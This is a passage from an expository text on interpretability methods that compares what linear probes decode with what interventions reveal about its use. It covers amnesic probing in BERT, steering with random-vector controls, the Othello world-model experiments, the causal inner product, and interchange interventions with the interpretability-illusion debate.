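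In one type of recurrent network, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate when tense was useless in training and 82.9% accurate when it could have helped. The corresponding accuracies were 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object. Guessing would have been right half the time.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When training began with random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the training task.

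In a simpler experiment, the networks' task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on narrower networks, which suggests that wide layers have more room for information the task doesn't require.

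Ravichander and colleagues used probes with a hidden layer, so their results concern decodability in general, not just linear decodability. The results also show only that training did not require the property. A network trained on past-tense sentences might still respond to the present tense if given a present-tense sentence, and someone would have to intervene on its activations to find out.

### Removing the direction

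To remove the direction of a unit vector u, researchers replace each activation h with h − (u·h)u. A new probe can often still find the factor along other directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeatedly trained a linear classifier and removed its directions until no new classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They did this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time.

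| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
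| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information did no harm. Probes detected coarse parts of speech more accurately still, and removing that information did a great deal of harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085.

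Six properties are too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero, and the number of deleted directions varied from 22 to 738. The random control also shows that the result for grammatical relations means little, since deleting almost any 738 of 768 dimensions ruins the model. The results for phrase boundaries are more convincing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses these boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends did lower accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. So BERT may make slight use of a property in some places but not in others.

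A second control checks whether the removal also destroyed other information, by giving the property back as an extra input and retraining the output layer. Word accuracy recovered to roughly its original level or above for every property except grammatical relations. Without this check, a drop in performance could come from losing any information that correlates with the property.

Deleting the probed direction can also fail to remove a factor that the network uses. In the cube from the first section, deleting the first coordinate leaves B and A XOR B. No linear probe can read A from these two coordinates, but A is their XOR, so a later nonlinear layer could still compute it. The network may also have a copy of the factor at another token.

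Another weakness of projection is that it depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues describe a study of how language models refuse requests, in which the researchers used the same difference of means both as a vector to add and as a direction to project out. Both interventions worked, but only projection requires choosing which directions count as perpendicular, so the two results support slightly different claims.

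### Steering and its controls

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv. If v is the probe's weight vector w, the probe's score rises by α|w|² regardless of how the change affects the rest of the network. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose α separately for each layer and prompt to push the probe's probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001, and nearly always reached the target. Reaching the target does not guarantee that the generated text is good, so the paper also used a language model to judge the text, without telling it how the text was produced.

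Bhardwaj and colleagues used a stricter measure in the robot experiment from the first section. They sized the shift so that the probe's output matched the correct value for a changed input, then compared the steered behaviour with the model's behaviour on that input.

A control with random vectors is necessary because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards and away from a category of story events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction changed the measure by −6.6 and −7.8 percentage points. Relative to that random direction, steering towards and away from the category with the probe's direction changed the measure by +23.7 and −17.8 points at the lower of these strengths, and by +33.9 and −24.9 at the higher. The effect therefore depended on the direction,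 and reversing the direction reversed its sign. The paper acknowledges that one random direction is little evidence of how others would behave. Testing several would show how much their effects vary.

Steering can succeed even when a feature is not linearly encoded. The average shift for A in the cube is (1, 0, 0). Adding it to (0, 0, 0) gives (1, 0, 0), a corner that no input occupies. If later layers depend only on the first coordinate, the output will change exactly as if A were true in every context, even though the actual shifts for A in different contexts are at right angles to each other.

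### Othello

The best-known intervention supporting a linear probe involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, with eight layers of width 512, on 20 million random games. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or any mention of a board. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of training all games with one of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

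The researchers then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They concluded that the model had a nonlinear representation of the board.

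*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same model with the other labels from the first section, which mark each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62–75% |
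| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

The intervention was meant to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding a single vector, the "mine" direction for that square, at each layer. It was tested on 1,000 positions. If the altered board had N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves were compared with them, and the errors were the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

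| Intervention | Errors when changing a disc's owner | Errors when erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The probe score shows that ownership is linearly decodable. The edits also show that later layers respond to the same directions, and do so as the rules of Othello require. A random change to the activations might disrupt the predictions, but it is very unlikely to produce the legal moves for one particular altered board. Each direction also worked across many positions, as we would expect if ownership is encoded in nearly the same way whatever else is on the board. This evidence matters more because *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for ownership succeed even on a model with one layer.

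Part of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model may combine the board with simpler shortcuts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later extended the decoding results, but with different methods. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervised labels.

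### Measuring and intervening

The Othello edits used a probe's weights as a steering vector, although the two are different kinds of object. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how they are related in a language model's final layer. There the probability of the next word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the activation and γ(y) is a fixed vector for each word. It follows that

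log(P("queen") / P("king")) = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king"))

If all pairs of words that differ only in gender are separated along one direction, that direction measures gender. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't reflect correlations in a dataset, such as French texts being more often about men.

Adding a vector that intervenes on gender should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" and leave the odds of the French "roi" against "king" unchanged. The vector must therefore have a positive dot product with the measuring vector for gender and a dot product of zero with the measuring vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender. Suppose that (1, 0) measures gender and (1, 1) measures whether the next word is French. Adding (1, 0) raises both scores by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises only the gender score.

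Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of vector through a "causal inner product", under which the measuring vectors of independent concepts are perpendicular. They multiply a measuring vector by a matrix M to get the intervention vector. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) and turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). For a real model, they estimate M as the inverse of the covariance of γ(y) over the whole vocabulary. They reason that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

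"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether LLaMA-2-7B represents 27 concepts as directions. For 26 of them, the difference between the two words in a pair aligned with the average difference of the other pairs much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. After the words "Long live the", adding the gender vector made "queen" the most probable next word, and adding more of it removed "king" from the top five. The gender vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king". Most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under the paper's estimated inner product.

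Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that this last result is almost automatic. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, about 0.02 at Gemma-2B's width of 2,048. Multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the word vectors out further. In a model whose width is at least its vocabulary size, this could make every pair exactly perpendicular.

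Their experiments tested a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, which uses the same inner product. Categories filled with random objects produced the same right angles as real categories of animals, and so did untrained word vectors. The directions for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The objection also weakens part of the steering result. Adding a vector in the final layer changes the log odds of two words by its dot product with the difference between their vectors. If nearly all vectors are perpendicular under this inner product, the odds of "King" against "king" should hardly move, whatever the model has learned. High dimensions don't explain why word pairs left out of the average align with it, so that alignment is the better evidence of shared directions. As Lee and colleagues note, the theorems apply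 only to the last layer, whereas most probing studies look at earlier ones.

### Accurate probes that steer poorly

Several studies from 2026 directly compare how well linear methods read information from activations with how well they control the model's output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that linear methods could detect failures in medical language models, but adding a fixed vector did not correct them. Erasing the decodable information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, a loss specific to those directions, so the model seems to use something along them. A direction can indicate that an answer is going wrong without containing the right answer, which may differ from case to case. The paper also cites a benchmark on Gemma-2 in which differences of means detected concepts best, but prompting controlled the output better than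 every steering method.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared steering vectors of equal length. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated two kinds of internal state with an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers steered with the probe's direction to discourage tool use, the model's average tool use was 1.24, compared with 1.76 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The paper concludes that separability and control diverge in this model. The lower tool use with the real probe suggests that its direction had some effect, but it did not give complete control despite the probe's perfect AUROC.

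*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens detects no trace of the answer. Researchers take these vectors from the activations of a model that has seen examples of a task, and add them to another run to make the model perform the task. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to an earlier activation. Because this readout is fixed, a probe with fitted weights might still have succeeded. The paper also cites evidence that factors become decodable earlier in training than they become steerable.

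A poor steering result is ambiguous. The network may not use the factor, or the researchers may have added the readout vector when they needed the encoding vector, chosen the wrong layer, or changed one copy of the factor while the network used another.

### Swapping and dormant directions

Swapping avoids an arbitrary choice of strength. With a unit vector v, researchers take the component from input A and put it into input B:

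h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

They then check how often the output is what it would have been if the factor had A's value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this score, called interchange intervention accuracy, and distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the directions that maximise it.

Swapping in a realistic value can still produce an unrealistic activation. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal to the output. Suppose the swap is along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. Replacing the value along v for an input of 1 with the value for an input of 5 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3,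 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, because the first unit differs between the inputs and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally zero.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. They searched for a direction that carries this order, once among the 3,072 nonlinear units of one block and once in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. The table's middle column shows how much of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. Values above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

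| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the nonlinear units | −8% | 0% |
| One direction among them | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| One direction in it | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63% |

Swapping one direction among the nonlinear units had a considerable effect, even though swapping all the units had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The same correction made little difference in the residual stream.

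Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They interpret a 4.2% rate of flipped predictions as a failure to find any structure, and contrast it with about 85% in their own work on another model. They also show that the correction can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third unit's direction keeps only 20% of its effect after its disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection about flipped predictions, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it flips few predictions alone.

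Wu and colleagues' counterexample is a good reason not to rely on the correction alone. Swapping the whole component is a simpler check, and it gives a clear result here. If replacing every unit with its value from the other input changes nothing, the model was not normally using those units to convey the order of the names.

A successful search is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. Distributed alignment search considers only linear directions. Suppose a researcher could instead use any invertible map between activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm, and the algorithm always gives the same answers as the network. The map could assign to each combination of variable values the activation of a real input that has that combination. Swapping a variable would then replace one real activation with another, and the output would match the algorithm's because the two agree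 on real inputs. Any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network would pass, however the network actually works.

Linear maps are much more restrictive, but in a wide layer a search over them can still fit its training examples. Researchers therefore need to test the direction they find on new inputs and in new contexts, as they would with a probe, and repeat the search on an untrained network.
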